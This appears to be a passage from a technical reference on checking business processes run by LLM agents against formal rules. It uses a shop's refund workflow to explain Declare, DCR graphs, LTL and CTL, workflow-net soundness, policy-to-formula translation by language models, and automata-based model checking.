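Declare's designers can add any template they can write as a formula, and the software runs the resulting automaton. DCR graphs have a fixed set of arrows and need no translation into temporal logic. Software can show the marking on the graph itself, so a clerk sees which events have happened, which are still due and which are blocked. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala present this and faster execution as the main advantages. Later versions add more arrows. *Distributed and Adversarial Resistant Workflow Execution on the Algorand Blockchain* (2022), for example, uses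 a "milestone" arrow, which blocks an event while another is pending.

Exclusion also lets the rules change during a case. In the hospital example, a nurse who doubts a prescription can record "don't trust". This excludes giving the medicine and makes the doctor's signature pending. When the doctor signs again, giving the medicine is included again. A condition stops applying when its source is excluded. If a login through the shop's customer portal excluded *authenticate*, payment would no longer have to wait for it.

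DCR graphs can express the rule that a case contains an even number of approvals, which LTLf cannot. The designer draws two boxes labelled *approve*, called "odd" and "even" here, and includes only "odd" at the start. When "odd" happens, it excludes itself, includes "even" and makes "even" pending. When "even" happens, it excludes itself and includes "odd" again. The case can end only when "even" is not pending, which is after an even number of approvals, including zero.

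### Frames for agents

A declarative specification leaves the choice of steps to whoever does the work, which suits agents that act within a frame. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) points out that a frame need not specify the whole process.

A frame can mix both styles. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (2026) combines a Petri net with Declare constraints on data and time, and applies them to clinical decisions. Given the steps taken so far, the system determines which next activities are both feasible and compliant. The 2007 system made a similar division. Because Declare is poorly suited to large or highly structured processes, the system handed such parts to YAWL, a conventional workflow system.

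Calvanese and colleagues distinguish operational frames, which specify the behaviour needed to reach a business goal, from normative frames, which set obligations, prohibitions and permissions (called deontic notions in philosophy and logic). In the manifesto's example, a norm requires an agent to reject student assignments handed in after the deadline. An operational frame might add that the agent looks up the student's name, records it in a database and sends an email. A single prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student could replace these three instructions. The agent could then decide whether to write the email or the database entry first.

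Agents can break norms but may be unable to break an operational specification. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo and colleagues define the specification so that it holds whatever the agents choose. In their travel-expense process, if an agent takes no valid action at a decision point, the case stays where it is. The shop's R1 is an operational specification if the payment software refuses unauthenticated payments. If the agent can call the bank directly, R1 is a norm, and the shop also needs to specify what should happen after a breach.

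### An obligation that can be breached and repaired

Suppose the shop decides that if an agent pays without authenticating the customer, a supervisor must *review* the payment afterwards. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, the term in legal reasoning for a duty that arises from the breach of another duty.

Simply joining this rule to R1 with "and" achieves nothing, because a trace with an unauthenticated payment has already violated R1 and no review can change that. The shop can instead write a weaker rule, using O for "once":

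$$\text{R1}'\!:\quad \mathsf{G}\big((pay \wedge \neg\,\mathsf{O}\,authenticate) \to \mathsf{F}\,review\big)$$

| Trace | R1 | R1′ |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, pay, close⟩ | true | true |
| ⟨receive, assess, pay, review, close⟩ | false | true |
| ⟨receive, assess, pay, close⟩ | false | false |

The shop can therefore use plain temporal formulas to distinguish clean, repaired and unrepaired cases, but only if it checks both R1 and R1′. If it checks only R1′, an agent could routinely pay first and review later, because that counts as just as good as authenticating.

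The repair must also come after the violation. The simpler formula ¬R1 → F review accepts ⟨receive, review, assess, pay, close⟩, in which the review came before there was anything to repair. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues) identifies this problem for compensation rules in general. It uses LDLf, the extension of LTLf with regular expressions, to require that the compensation come after the original rule has become impossible to satisfy.

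### Whether norms need their own language

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that LTL may be unsuitable for checking compliance with real-life norms. The argument relies on repaired breaches, which the law can treat as legal, though less ideal than no breach. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) replied that the problem comes from poorly translating "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". Under that translation, nobody could breach an obligation and still comply, and a manager permitted to approve refunds would have to approve one eventually. The reply describes a run in which every forbidden collection of personal data is later compensated, and finds nothing paradoxical in it. The refund example supports the reply because R1 and R1′ together make the distinction Governatori wanted.

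Still, neither formula records that R1 is the duty and R1′ the fallback. A deontic layer would store this, along with who has the duty. R2 requires a decision on every request but doesn't specify who is at fault if none comes. A deontic layer could also track each breach separately. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) recounts that researchers first marked breaches with a general "violation" proposition, then numbered these propositions to show which norm had been violated. The paper also criticises an LTL-based approach in which a violated norm can never become active again. R1 has the same weakness. One unauthenticated payment makes it false for the whole case, so its verdict is the same for one such payment as for five.

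Permissions are harder to express as formulas, because a trace shows what people did, not what they were allowed to do. Declare avoids most of this problem by allowing everything that no constraint forbids. Exceptions are more awkward because they require changes to existing formulas. For example, if a manager may waive authentication for a customer at the counter, the shop has to rewrite R1 as (¬pay) W (authenticate ∨ waive). This is easy with five rules, but with several hundred from different departments, somebody has to find every formula the exception affects.

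The case against a separate layer is that the shop would have to maintain a second language and translate it back into temporal formulas to use the satisfiability tests. Some of the layer's benefits are also available without it. The 2007 Declare system had optional constraints, which came with an importance level from 1 to 10 and a warning that the user could override. In its hotel example, the receptionist decided whether to bill a guest for additional cleaning. If the user were an LLM agent, the model would decide whether to break an optional constraint. De Giacomo and colleagues also use LDLf to state which of two conflicting rules takes priority, for example when a patient has two illnesses and the treatment guidelines contradict each other.

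Calvanese and colleagues propose adding deontic notions to Declare but list how to specify frames among the open research challenges. For the refund process, labelling each formula with its owner, severity and repair rule is probably enough. A deontic language is more likely to be worth the effort where laws, contracts and internal policies keep creating exceptions to one another.

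## Branching-time logic and what remains possible

R4 requires that closing a case remain possible from every point the case can reach. LTL and Declare formulas describe one trace at a time, and a trace contains only the steps taken. Formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describe a state and everything that could happen from it.

### The tree of continuations

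Once authentication and assessment are both complete, a refund case can continue with a rejection, a payment, or an approval and then a payment, and each of these leads to closing. If we draw every possible next step from a state, and every step after those, we get a tree whose branches are the runs still possible from that state. By convention every branch is infinite, so a closed case stays in its final state forever.

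CTL puts a path quantifier directly in front of each temporal operator. A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here". Three combinations are enough to define the rest:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s &\models \mathsf{EX}\,\varphi &&\text{iff some next state of } s \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\
s &\models \mathsf{E}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi) &&\text{iff some path from } s \text{ satisfies } \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi\\
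s &\models \mathsf{A}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi) &&\text{iff every path from } s \text{ satisfies } \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi
\end{aligned}
$$

EF φ, short for E(true U φ), means that some continuation reaches φ. AF φ, short for A(true U φ), means that every continuation reaches φ. AG φ, short for ¬EF¬φ, means that φ holds in every state the case can reach from the current state.

*"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Leslie Lamport, 1980), an early comparison of linear-time and branching-time logic, takes its title from the difference between EF and AF. In LTL, "not never" and "eventually" mean the same thing, because a formula is evaluated over only one future. When there are several futures, an event can be possible (EF) without being certain (AF).

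R4 combines two of these operators:

$$\text{R4}:\quad \mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,closed$$

Here *closed* describes a state and is true in the net's final marking. If we used the event *close* instead, the formula would fail in every closed case, because nobody can close the case again. We can check R4 on the refund net by working backwards from the final marking. The settled marking leads to the final one. The approved marking and the marking with both checks complete lead to the settled one, and so on back to the start. All eight markings satisfy EF *closed*, so R4 holds.

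Now suppose the shop adds an activity once both checks are complete. It might let the agent *ask* the customer for more documents, which leaves the case in the same state. Or it might let the agent *escalate* the case to a queue that nobody ever empties. At the start of the case, the formulas then have these values:

| Model | EF closed | AG EF closed | AF closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| original net | true | true | true |
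| with *ask* | true | true | false |
| with *escalate* | true | false | false |

### Why LTL cannot express R4

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. In one system with an open case, the agent can either ask for documents or close the case at each step. In a second system, the agent can only ask for documents.

Suppose some LTL formula φ expressed R4. Closing always remains possible in the first system, so φ would be true of all its runs. The second system has a single run, in which the agent asks forever, and this is also a run of the first system. So φ would be true of the second system too. But nobody can close the case there, so φ does not express R4. Emerson and Halpern (1986) use the same construction in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* to prove that LTL cannot express EF.

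LTLf does no better, because the second system never finishes a run and so satisfies every LTLf formula for lack of a counterexample. A company that checks only the log of its closed cases has the same problem, since that log omits the stuck cases.

Two systems can have the same runs and still differ in what remains possible. In one shop, a clerk assesses each claim and then decides whether to pay or reject it. In another, a router sends each claim on arrival to one of two teams. Both teams assess claims, but one always pays and the other always rejects. The shops have the same two possible runs, ⟨receive, assess, pay⟩ and ⟨receive, assess, reject⟩. If we label each state with the event that led to it, AG(assess → EF pay) is true of the first shop and false of the second. Lecture slides from ENS Paris-Saclay use a formula of this form and a pair of models that satisfy the same LTL formulas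 to show that LTL cannot express possibility. Nobody can distinguish the two shops from a log, however long, unless it also records the routing.

We can still answer part of the question with an LTL tool. If we check G ¬*closed* ("the case never closes") and the check fails, the counterexample is a run in which the case closes, so EF *closed* holds in the initial state. To verify R4, we would have to repeat the check from every reachable state.

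### What CTL cannot express

LTL can also express properties that CTL can't. The standard example is F G p, "eventually always p". Suppose a customer may reopen a closed case once, after which the shop closes it for good. Every run satisfies F G *closed*, because either the customer never reopens the case or the second closing is permanent.

The obvious CTL version, AF AG *closed*, is false here. If the customer never reopens the case, it stays closed, but at every moment the customer still could reopen it, so AG *closed* never becomes true on that run. This rules out only one formula. To rule out all CTL formulas, Emerson and Halpern built two infinite sequences of models. The property distinguishes the *i*-th model of one sequence from the *i*-th model of the other, but no CTL formula of length *i* or less does. Every CTL formula has a finite length, so each one fails to distinguish some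 pair. Conversely, LTL cannot express AF AG p, as *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) notes.

Emerson and Halpern defined the logic CTL\*, which contains both LTL and CTL. It allows A or E in front of any combination of temporal operators, so A F G *closed* is a formula, and every LTL formula φ can be written as A φ. Every CTL formula, including R4, is also a CTL\* formula.

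For processes that end, CTL's inability to express F G p hardly matters. On a finite trace, F G p means only that p holds at the last event, and CTL can require p in every final state. LTL's inability to express possibility is harder to work around. Emerson and Halpern considered linear-time logic generally adequate for verifying existing concurrent programs, where people usually want properties that hold on all runs. They argued for branching-time logic where a specification must guarantee that certain alternatives exist. R4 is such a specification, while R1 to R3 are properties of all runs.

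### Soundness of workflow nets

Process researchers were checking a general version of R4 long before LLM agents. They use workflow nets, which are Petri nets with one start place, one end place, and everything else on some path between the two. In *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (2011), van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues call such a net sound if it meets three conditions. In CTL, with *final* for the marking that has one token in the end place and none elsewhere, they are:

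| Condition | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Option to complete | the case can always still reach the final marking | AG EF final |
| Proper completion | when the end place has a token, all other places are empty | AG(end → others empty) |
| No dead activities | some route through the net executes each activity | EF t, for each activity t |

The option to complete is R4 stated for any workflow net. It implies proper completion. A token in the end place never moves, and every activity produces at least one token, so leftover tokens elsewhere can never disappear. Testing both conditions is still useful because a failure of proper completion points to where the leftover token is.

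The refund net is sound. Now suppose its designer starts the two checks in parallel with a + gateway but joins them with a × gateway, which passes each token on without waiting for the other. In the Petri net, *authenticate* and *assess* then both put their token in a single "ready" place, and *pay* needs only one token from it. Leaving out the other activities, one run looks like this:

| Activity | Tokens afterwards |
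|---|---|
| receive | to authenticate, to assess |
| assess | to authenticate, ready |
| pay | to authenticate, end |
| authenticate | ready, end |
| pay | end, end |

The shop has paid the customer twice, the first time without checking who was asking. *Receive* produces two tokens, and every later activity removes one and adds one. The net can never reach the final marking, which has only one token, so the option to complete fails from the start. Proper completion fails at the first payment, but no activity is dead.

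R1 to R3 did not forbid paying a refund twice, but a soundness check exposes this design error without any rule about payments. The check cannot replace R1, because a net that always pays first and authenticates afterwards is still sound.

Errors like this are common. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 process models from various sources that found errors in at least 10% of them. In a well-known collection of 604 models from the software company SAP, 20.9% had errors. Many of those errors came from splitting the flow with one type of gateway and joining it with another.

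### What "possible" means for an LLM agent

Developers often write the workflow of an LLM agent as a graph, with model calls, tools and human reviews as nodes. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) extract such graphs from four agent frameworks and check, among other things, the formula AG EF *exit*, which holds when every reachable node can reach an exit. Among the 18 workflows they wrote for testing, those that violate the formula include a brainstorming session in which agents take turns forever and an email workflow that stops at the draft because nothing connects it to the sending step.

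Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the plan that an agent writes for a single task. The plan is a short program, which their software turns into a graph of states and checks against CTL formulas before any tool runs. In one banking task, the user wants the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. AF would be too strong because the password should often stay as it is. The system instead generates a formula like this:

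$$\mathsf{AG}(read\_transactions \to \mathsf{EF}\,update\_password)$$

They remark that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples. This is true of their security policies, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer, but LTL cannot express the password formula. In a test on 20 pairs of handwritten plans, each with one correct and one violating plan, the checker gave the right answer on every pair. Six of the pairs used a formula with E.

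Both systems ignore the conditions on branches and assume any branch can be taken. This is cautious for a rule like R1, because the graph contains every real run and perhaps some impossible ones. If no path in the graph has a payment before authentication, no real run does either. But an EF formula can be true only because of an impossible path. For example, a plan that changes the password only if the number of transactions is negative would pass the check above.

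*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the tree from observed behaviour, by running household agents in a simulator and merging several runs, and then checks CTL formulas on it. In such a tree, EF φ means the agent reached φ in at least one run, which is better evidence about the agent than a path in a diagram. AG φ means only that no sampled run violated φ, and the paper states that the method gives no formal guarantee.

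The preprint *AgentVerify* (2026) also applies temporal logic to LLM agents, but its 23 rule templates are in LTL, and it mentions CTL\* only as future work. Its results are therefore not evidence about checking what remains possible, and they are weak evidence even for LTL. The test had 15 synthetic scenarios, each run three times. Analysis of complete traces missed two of the 15 violations, and simple before-and-after checks on each action missed three, but the difference is not statistically significant. The preprint's own runtime monitor missed 14. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* places the study in its "high" risk-of-bias group.

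Even with a perfect graph, EF says only that a path exists. Sometimes this is exactly what the process owner wants. Suppose a manager must always be able to take over a case from the agent and close it. AF *takeover* would be the wrong rule, since it would force the manager to intervene in every case. The shop wants the option to be there and hopes that nobody needs it. It should, however, make sure that the path consists of the manager's own steps:

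$$\mathsf{AG}(\neg closed \to \mathsf{EX}\,takeover)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{AG}(takeover \to \mathsf{EX}\,closed)$$

R4 alone is weaker, because the path that makes it true may depend on the agent calling *pay* or the customer sending a document. Unlike strategic logics such as ATL, CTL does not represent who chooses each step. The manager must also be able to take these steps in the actual software, since the model may include a takeover transition that the manager's account lacks permission to perform.

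R4 is misleading when the path to closing depends on a choice that the agent never makes. In the version of the process with *ask*, the agent might keep responding to the same blurry receipt by asking for a better one. R4 holds throughout because the case could close at any moment, but the customer never gets a decision. If the agent picked each available step at random with a fixed, non-zero probability, R4 would guarantee that the case eventually closes. But an LLM agent's choice depends on the conversation, and nothing guarantees that the probability of closing stays above zero.

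The model's states can hide this, because one marking represents every conversation that leads to it. Payment may be possible from the marking "both checks complete" but impossible for a particular customer whose first message led the agent to decide on a rejection. The shop with two teams had the same problem, except that here the routing happens inside the agent.

If the shop wants every case to close, it has to require AF *closed* and change the process so that the formula is true. For example, the software could stop offering the *ask* tool after the third request. The agent would then have to reject the claim, pay it or send it for approval, and every path would lead to closing. This assumes that the agent and the manager keep acting. If either might stop responding, the model needs a waiting step that can repeat forever, which makes AF *closed* false again until the shop adds a timeout.

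## Turning written policies into correct formulas

R1 to R5 are worded so that each has one clear meaning. Most company policies are looser because companies write them for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. A model checker or monitor tests exactly the formula it receives. If that formula differs from the policy, the check can correctly report that an agent satisfies the formula even though the agent violates the policy.

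### One sentence, three formulas

Suppose the shop's policy contains the sentence "the manager must approve large refunds after assessment". To keep amounts out of the formulas, we consider only cases with a large refund. The sentence then has at least three readings, given short names here:

- Duty: after every assessment, the manager eventually approves. G(assess → F approve)
- Order: the manager does not approve before the first assessment. (¬approve) W assess
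- Gate: nobody pays unless the manager has already approved, after an assessment. G(pay → O(approve ∧ O assess))

| Trace | Duty | Order | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, reject, close⟩ | false | true | true |
| ⟨receive, authenticate, approve, assess, approve, pay, close⟩ | true | false | true |
| ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, pay, approve, close⟩ | true | true | false |

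Each trace violates exactly one formula, so any two of the formulas disagree on two of the traces.

Duty makes every rejected claim a violation unless the manager also approves it. Order lets the agent pay first and ask for approval afterwards. The shop probably means Gate. In the refund net, approval becomes possible only after assessment, so every route satisfies Order, but Gate fails because the net also has a route straight from assessment to payment. A shop that formalised its policy as Order would get a valid proof and still pay large refunds without approval.

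If the customer sends new documents and the agent assesses the claim again, Gate accepts the approval from before the second assessment. The policy's author may not have considered whether that approval should still count.

Software can find differences between two candidate formulas φ and ψ by searching for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the policy's owner can look at the trace and decide whether the shop should allow it, even if they can't read either formula.

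Experts who write formulas by hand also leave out parts of a policy. The retail policy used in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The hand-written condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so it matches the policy only if the refund tool makes those checks.

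### Rules that hold because nothing happens

Duty holds vacuously on ⟨receive, reject, close⟩, meaning it is true only because nobody assessed anything. In a log, the shop can detect this by counting assessments, which are Duty's activations. For a workflow model, the shop can replace the required response with "false" and run the model checker on the result, G(assess → false), which is equivalent to G ¬assess. If the model satisfies this stronger formula, no run contains an assessment and Duty holds vacuously. If it doesn't, the counterexample is a run with an assessment, which the shop can read to see how the rule applies.

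A vacuous result often has a simple cause, such as a wrong name. If the payment tool is called *issue_refund* but R1 refers to *pay*, R1 holds in every case, even when the agent pays an impostor.

Whole sets of rules can have the same defect. The survey rules discussed earlier were consistent but made payment impossible. *A Hierarchy of Composition Procedures for Logic-Based Workflow Patterns* (Klimek, 2026) defines a stricter test than consistency. Each group of formulas has a start condition and an end condition. The formulas must be satisfiable together with the requirements that the start and end never coincide and that every start eventually leads to an end. Some behaviour that satisfies the specification must also reach the start, and some must reach the end. With assessment as the start and payment as the end, the survey rules pass the satisfiability test but fail the reachability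 test.

### How accurately language models translate policies

Few policy owners know temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to write the formulas. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues asked five experts for English sentences that would be hard to translate, each with its intended formula. The 36 sentences used letters for events. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, matched the expert's meaning on 16 (44%). The tool also shows which part of the formula came from which phrase, and after at most three rounds of corrections to these parts, the total rose to 31 (86%). The researchers made the corrections themselves and could check them against the intended formulas, so a shop's policy owner would probably do worse.

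At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b immediately or one step later. The model produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The sentence could also reasonably mean that b must hold at both of the next two steps.

Two formulas can also look different but mean the same thing. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a and the model wrote a U (b ∨ G a). These formulas are true of exactly the same traces, although Cosler and colleagues present the difference as an ambiguity that a user has to resolve. A fair test therefore has to check whether formulas are equivalent rather than compare their text.

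Fuggitti and Chakraborti's *NL2LTL* package matches a sentence to one of a fixed set of Declare templates instead of generating a free-form formula. It returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a confidence score and a translation back into English, and can filter out candidates that conflict with or follow from others. The paper reports no accuracy figures. In its sample output, the top candidate for "Send me a Slack after receiving a Gmail" was chain response(Slack, Gmail), which requires a Gmail message directly after every Slack message. This reverses the order, yet the package gave it a confidence above 99.9999%. The English translation makes the mistake easy to spot, so a user should trust the translation more than the score. NL2LTL got one of the experts' 36 sentences right, though most of them did not fit its templates.

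Sentences about a and b also leave out a step that every real policy needs, connecting its words to events in the software. If a policy uses the word "sign-off", the translator has to match it to *approve*. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark built to measure this step separately. It contains thousands of sentences about a warehouse, traffic lights and search and rescue, generated from 43 templates. Each sentence comes with a correct formula, a trace that satisfies it and a trace that violates it.

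When the researchers replaced the event phrases with placeholders, leaving only the logic to translate, nl2spec with GPT-4.1-mini got 88% to 92% right, NL2LTL got 37% to 42%, and a small model trained for the task got 100%. When the systems also had to find the phrases and match them to events, scores fell to between 26% and 60%. In the warehouse, for example, they had to match "long chair" to the object *bench*.

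Even these lower scores may overstate accuracy. They are almost identical to the share of formulas that classified both sample traces correctly, which even a wrong formula can do. In the warehouse, no method matched all the phrases in a sentence correctly more than 13% of the time, yet 46% of the best system's formulas counted as correct.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that leading models write syntactically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended property. Its much-quoted range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct meaning comes from a benchmark for PDDL, not temporal logic. PDDL is a language that describes planning problems by their starting situation, goal and available actions. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the upper one is for the best model trained specially for the task.

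Two papers find a similar gap for temporal formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts small models' output to valid grammar and gives them relevant examples. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) combines a trained model with grammar restrictions and automatic repair.

| Source | System | Target language | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | GPT-4o, without examples | PDDL | 96.1% | 24.8% |
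| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with both aids | LTL | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | its own system | LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |

*NeuroNL2LTL* also tested whether its formulas were satisfiable and non-trivial, and 86.2% of all outputs passed. At least 58% of the outputs therefore passed every automatic test but had the wrong meaning. Tests for consistency and vacuity can catch broken formulas, but a formula can pass them without matching the policy.

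Stronger general-purpose models do much better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from seven real software documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 75%. The models chose their own propositions, so they did not need the matching step that caused many of the failures in VLTL-Bench.

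Only 17% of translations were correct for the hardest requirement, which looked simple. It permits a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical attempt was G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where *a* is the relevant operating mode, *e* and *h* are the two conditions, and *p* means that the override is permitted. When *e* or *h* is true, the left side of the arrow is false, so the formula holds whether or not the override is permitted. It therefore fails to prohibit the override under the two conditions. Refund policies often contain similar sentences, such as "agents may pay directly except when the claim is disputed".

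*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested translation on a real customer-service policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the policy, the list of tools and a worked example, and wrote the rules for the paper's system, Agent-C. An agent based on Qwen3-8B then handled ordinary retail tasks under these rules. It complied with the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as with the hand-written rules.

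The model-written rule in the printed example has two problems, although the paper calls both it and the hand-written version correct. The hand-written rule for opening a customer's account requires an earlier identity lookup that returned the same customer. The model's rule requires only that some lookup succeeded, so a customer could identify themselves honestly and then have the agent open somebody else's account. The model's version also includes what the paper describes as many additional checks, which are six rules of the form "this action requires an earlier account lookup", joined by "or". Each rule holds vacuously if its action never occurs, so the whole group holds whenever one of the six actions is missing from the trace. The test could hardly reveal either problem, because its customers were not trying to cheat. The paper has adversarial tasks about other people's orders, but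 the model-written rules were not run on them.

Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a perfect translator would have to ask whether the shop meant Duty, Order or Gate, because the sentence doesn't contain that information.

### Building rules from checked pieces

Another approach is to write fewer formulas from scratch. In Klimek's scheme, a specialist defines a pattern once, such as a sequence or a choice, and checks its formulas. Analysts then fill in the activities and combine patterns into larger ones without writing any logic.

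Simply collecting the formulas of individual patterns can produce the wrong requirements for a process that combines them. *Logic Mining from Process Logs* (Klimek and Witek, 2025) defines a two-step sequence of *a* and *b* by three formulas: F a, G(a → F b) and G ¬(a ∧ b). Suppose the shop puts the sequence "approve, pay" on the branch for large refunds. If F approve then applies to the whole process, every case needs an approval, including small refunds and rejections. Klimek therefore distinguishes whether a pattern appears in the diagram from whether a particular case executes it, and applies the formulas of a conditional branch only when the case takes that branch.

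A checked pattern can still be weaker than its name suggests. The three formulas for the sequence "assess, approve" also accept ⟨approve, assess, approve⟩, where an approval comes first. An analyst who relies on the word "sequence" would expect both Duty and Order but get only something like Duty. Klimek also points out that checks on single patterns don't cover how patterns interact. Each survey rule was harmless alone, so the shop has to repeat the satisfiability and reachability tests on the combined set.

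### Learning rules from the log

If nobody has written the rules down, software can propose some from past cases. Klimek and Witek use the Inductive Miner algorithm to turn an event log into a process tree, which nests sequences, choices, parallel blocks and loops. They match the parts of the tree to ten patterns and generate the corresponding formulas. They then use automated theorem provers to test the formulas for consistency and against stated requirements. They applied the method to event logs, including two real ones from healthcare and finance.

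All such methods share a weakness, which is that a log records what people and agents did, not necessarily what the policy requires. If every agent last month authenticated customers before assessing claims, a miner can propose that order as a rule, even though the shop allows either order. If agents often paid without authenticating anyone, the log provides no basis for proposing R1. The Inductive Miner can ignore rare behaviour as noise, but frequency does not distinguish mistakes from legitimate exceptions. A setting that discards three improper payments may also discard three cases in which a manager properly waived authentication at the counter.

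A miner also has to discard rules that hold only vacuously, such as "every approval is followed by a survey" in a log without approvals. The shop can then ask the policy's owner about the remaining rules, particularly those that contradict the written policy.

### Choosing and recording the events

A formula can refer only to what the log records. If the shop's software logs the identity check, the assessment and the payment as one event called *process refund*, R1 cannot be tested. Separate events help only if each has a precise meaning. If *authenticate* records any call to the identity tool, a failed lookup counts as authentication. The hand-written rules for Agent-C therefore also require that the lookup did not return "user not found".

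Language models often formulate propositions wrongly. This was the second most common error that Newcomb and Ochoa recorded, after missing parts of the requirement. Models packed several conditions into one proposition, or created separate propositions for an event and its opposite. If *approved* and *refused* are unrelated propositions, a trace can make both true.

The effect of a missing event depends on its role in the rule. If the manager approves a refund by phone and nobody records it, Gate reports a violation that did not occur. If the payment is missing from the log, Gate reports nothing, even when the agent paid without approval. The shop should therefore check most carefully that its log includes the events that trigger its rules, for example by comparing logged payments with the bank statement.

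Events in the wrong order can cause both kinds of error. Where the timestamps do not show the order, as in the hospital log, which records only dates, the shop can evaluate R1 on both possible orders and report "unknown" if the results differ. This is safer than relying on the order in which the records are stored.

Some propositions are an agent's beliefs. "The photo shows real damage" may be a language model's judgement, and a formula that treats it as a fact hides how well founded it is. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace true and false with three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ observations in favour, $s$ against and a usual default weight of 2, they are

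$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A single favourable check of the photo gives a belief of 1/3 and an uncertainty of 2/3. Seven favourable checks and three unfavourable ones give a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. If we start from even odds, the estimated probability of real damage is 2/3 in both cases. A cut-off at 60% would therefore make the proposition true both times, even though the first result is based on one check and the second on ten checks that partly disagreed.

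The logic's temporal operators combine such opinions over time, and the user sets the thresholds at which a rule counts as satisfied or violated. The logic is an early proposal, illustrated on a simple example, and it lacks the "until" operator that R1's formula needs. R1 doesn't need beliefs, though, because the identity tool records whether the check succeeded. No such record exists for the photo, so the shop has to decide how much uncertainty it accepts before the agent pays.

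## Checking a workflow before it runs

Once the shop's formulas correctly express its policy, the shop can test its workflow model before an agent handles any cases. A model checker either shows that a formula holds on every path in the model or returns a counterexample, a path that violates the formula.

### Searching for a violation

Suppose a developer builds the refund process as a graph in which authentication comes before assessment. Later, they add a shortcut from *receive* straight to *assess*, so that customers get a quick first opinion on their claim. They forget to require authentication afterwards. The graph now has these arrows:

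| Step | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| start | receive |
| receive | authenticate, assess (the shortcut) |
| authenticate | assess |
| assess | pay, reject, approve |
| approve | pay |
| pay | close |
| reject | close |

Software can find such a flaw with the classic procedure for linear-time formulas, which Vardi and Wolper described in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986). Every linear-time formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. The checker builds this automaton for the negation of the rule, then looks for a run of the workflow that the automaton accepts.

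For R1, the checker starts by negating (¬pay) W authenticate. Because only one event happens at a time, the negation simplifies to

$$(\neg authenticate)\ \mathsf{U}\ pay$$

which means that a payment happens with no authentication before it. The automaton for this formula has three states:

| Current state | After *authenticate* | After *pay* | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | safe | violated | waiting |
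| safe | safe | safe | safe |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

It begins in "waiting" and accepts a trace that leaves it in "violated".

Next, the checker combines the workflow and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product is a pair $(v, q)$, where $v$ is the last step taken and $q$ is the automaton's state. If the workflow has an arrow from $v$ to $v'$, the product has an arrow

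$$(v,\,q)\ \to\ (v',\,\delta(q, v'))$$

where $\delta(q, v')$ is the automaton's entry in the table above for state $q$ and event $v'$. The automaton's state adds the one fact about the past that R1 needs. For example, the workflow has a single *assess* step, but the product distinguishes an assessment after authentication from one without it.

The checker then searches the product outwards from the start:

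| Events so far | Pairs reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | (start, waiting) |
| 1 | (receive, waiting) |
| 2 | (authenticate, safe), (assess, waiting) |
| 3 | (assess, safe), (approve, waiting), (reject, waiting), (pay, violated) |

The last pair is a violation. The checker follows the arrows back to the start to get the counterexample ⟨receive, assess, pay⟩. No counterexample is shorter, because the search covers all shorter paths first. Adding *close* gives the unauthenticated refund from the beginning of this reference.

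If the developer removes the shortcut, the search reaches eight pairs and then finds no new ones. None of the eight contains "violated", so R1 holds for every run of the graph.

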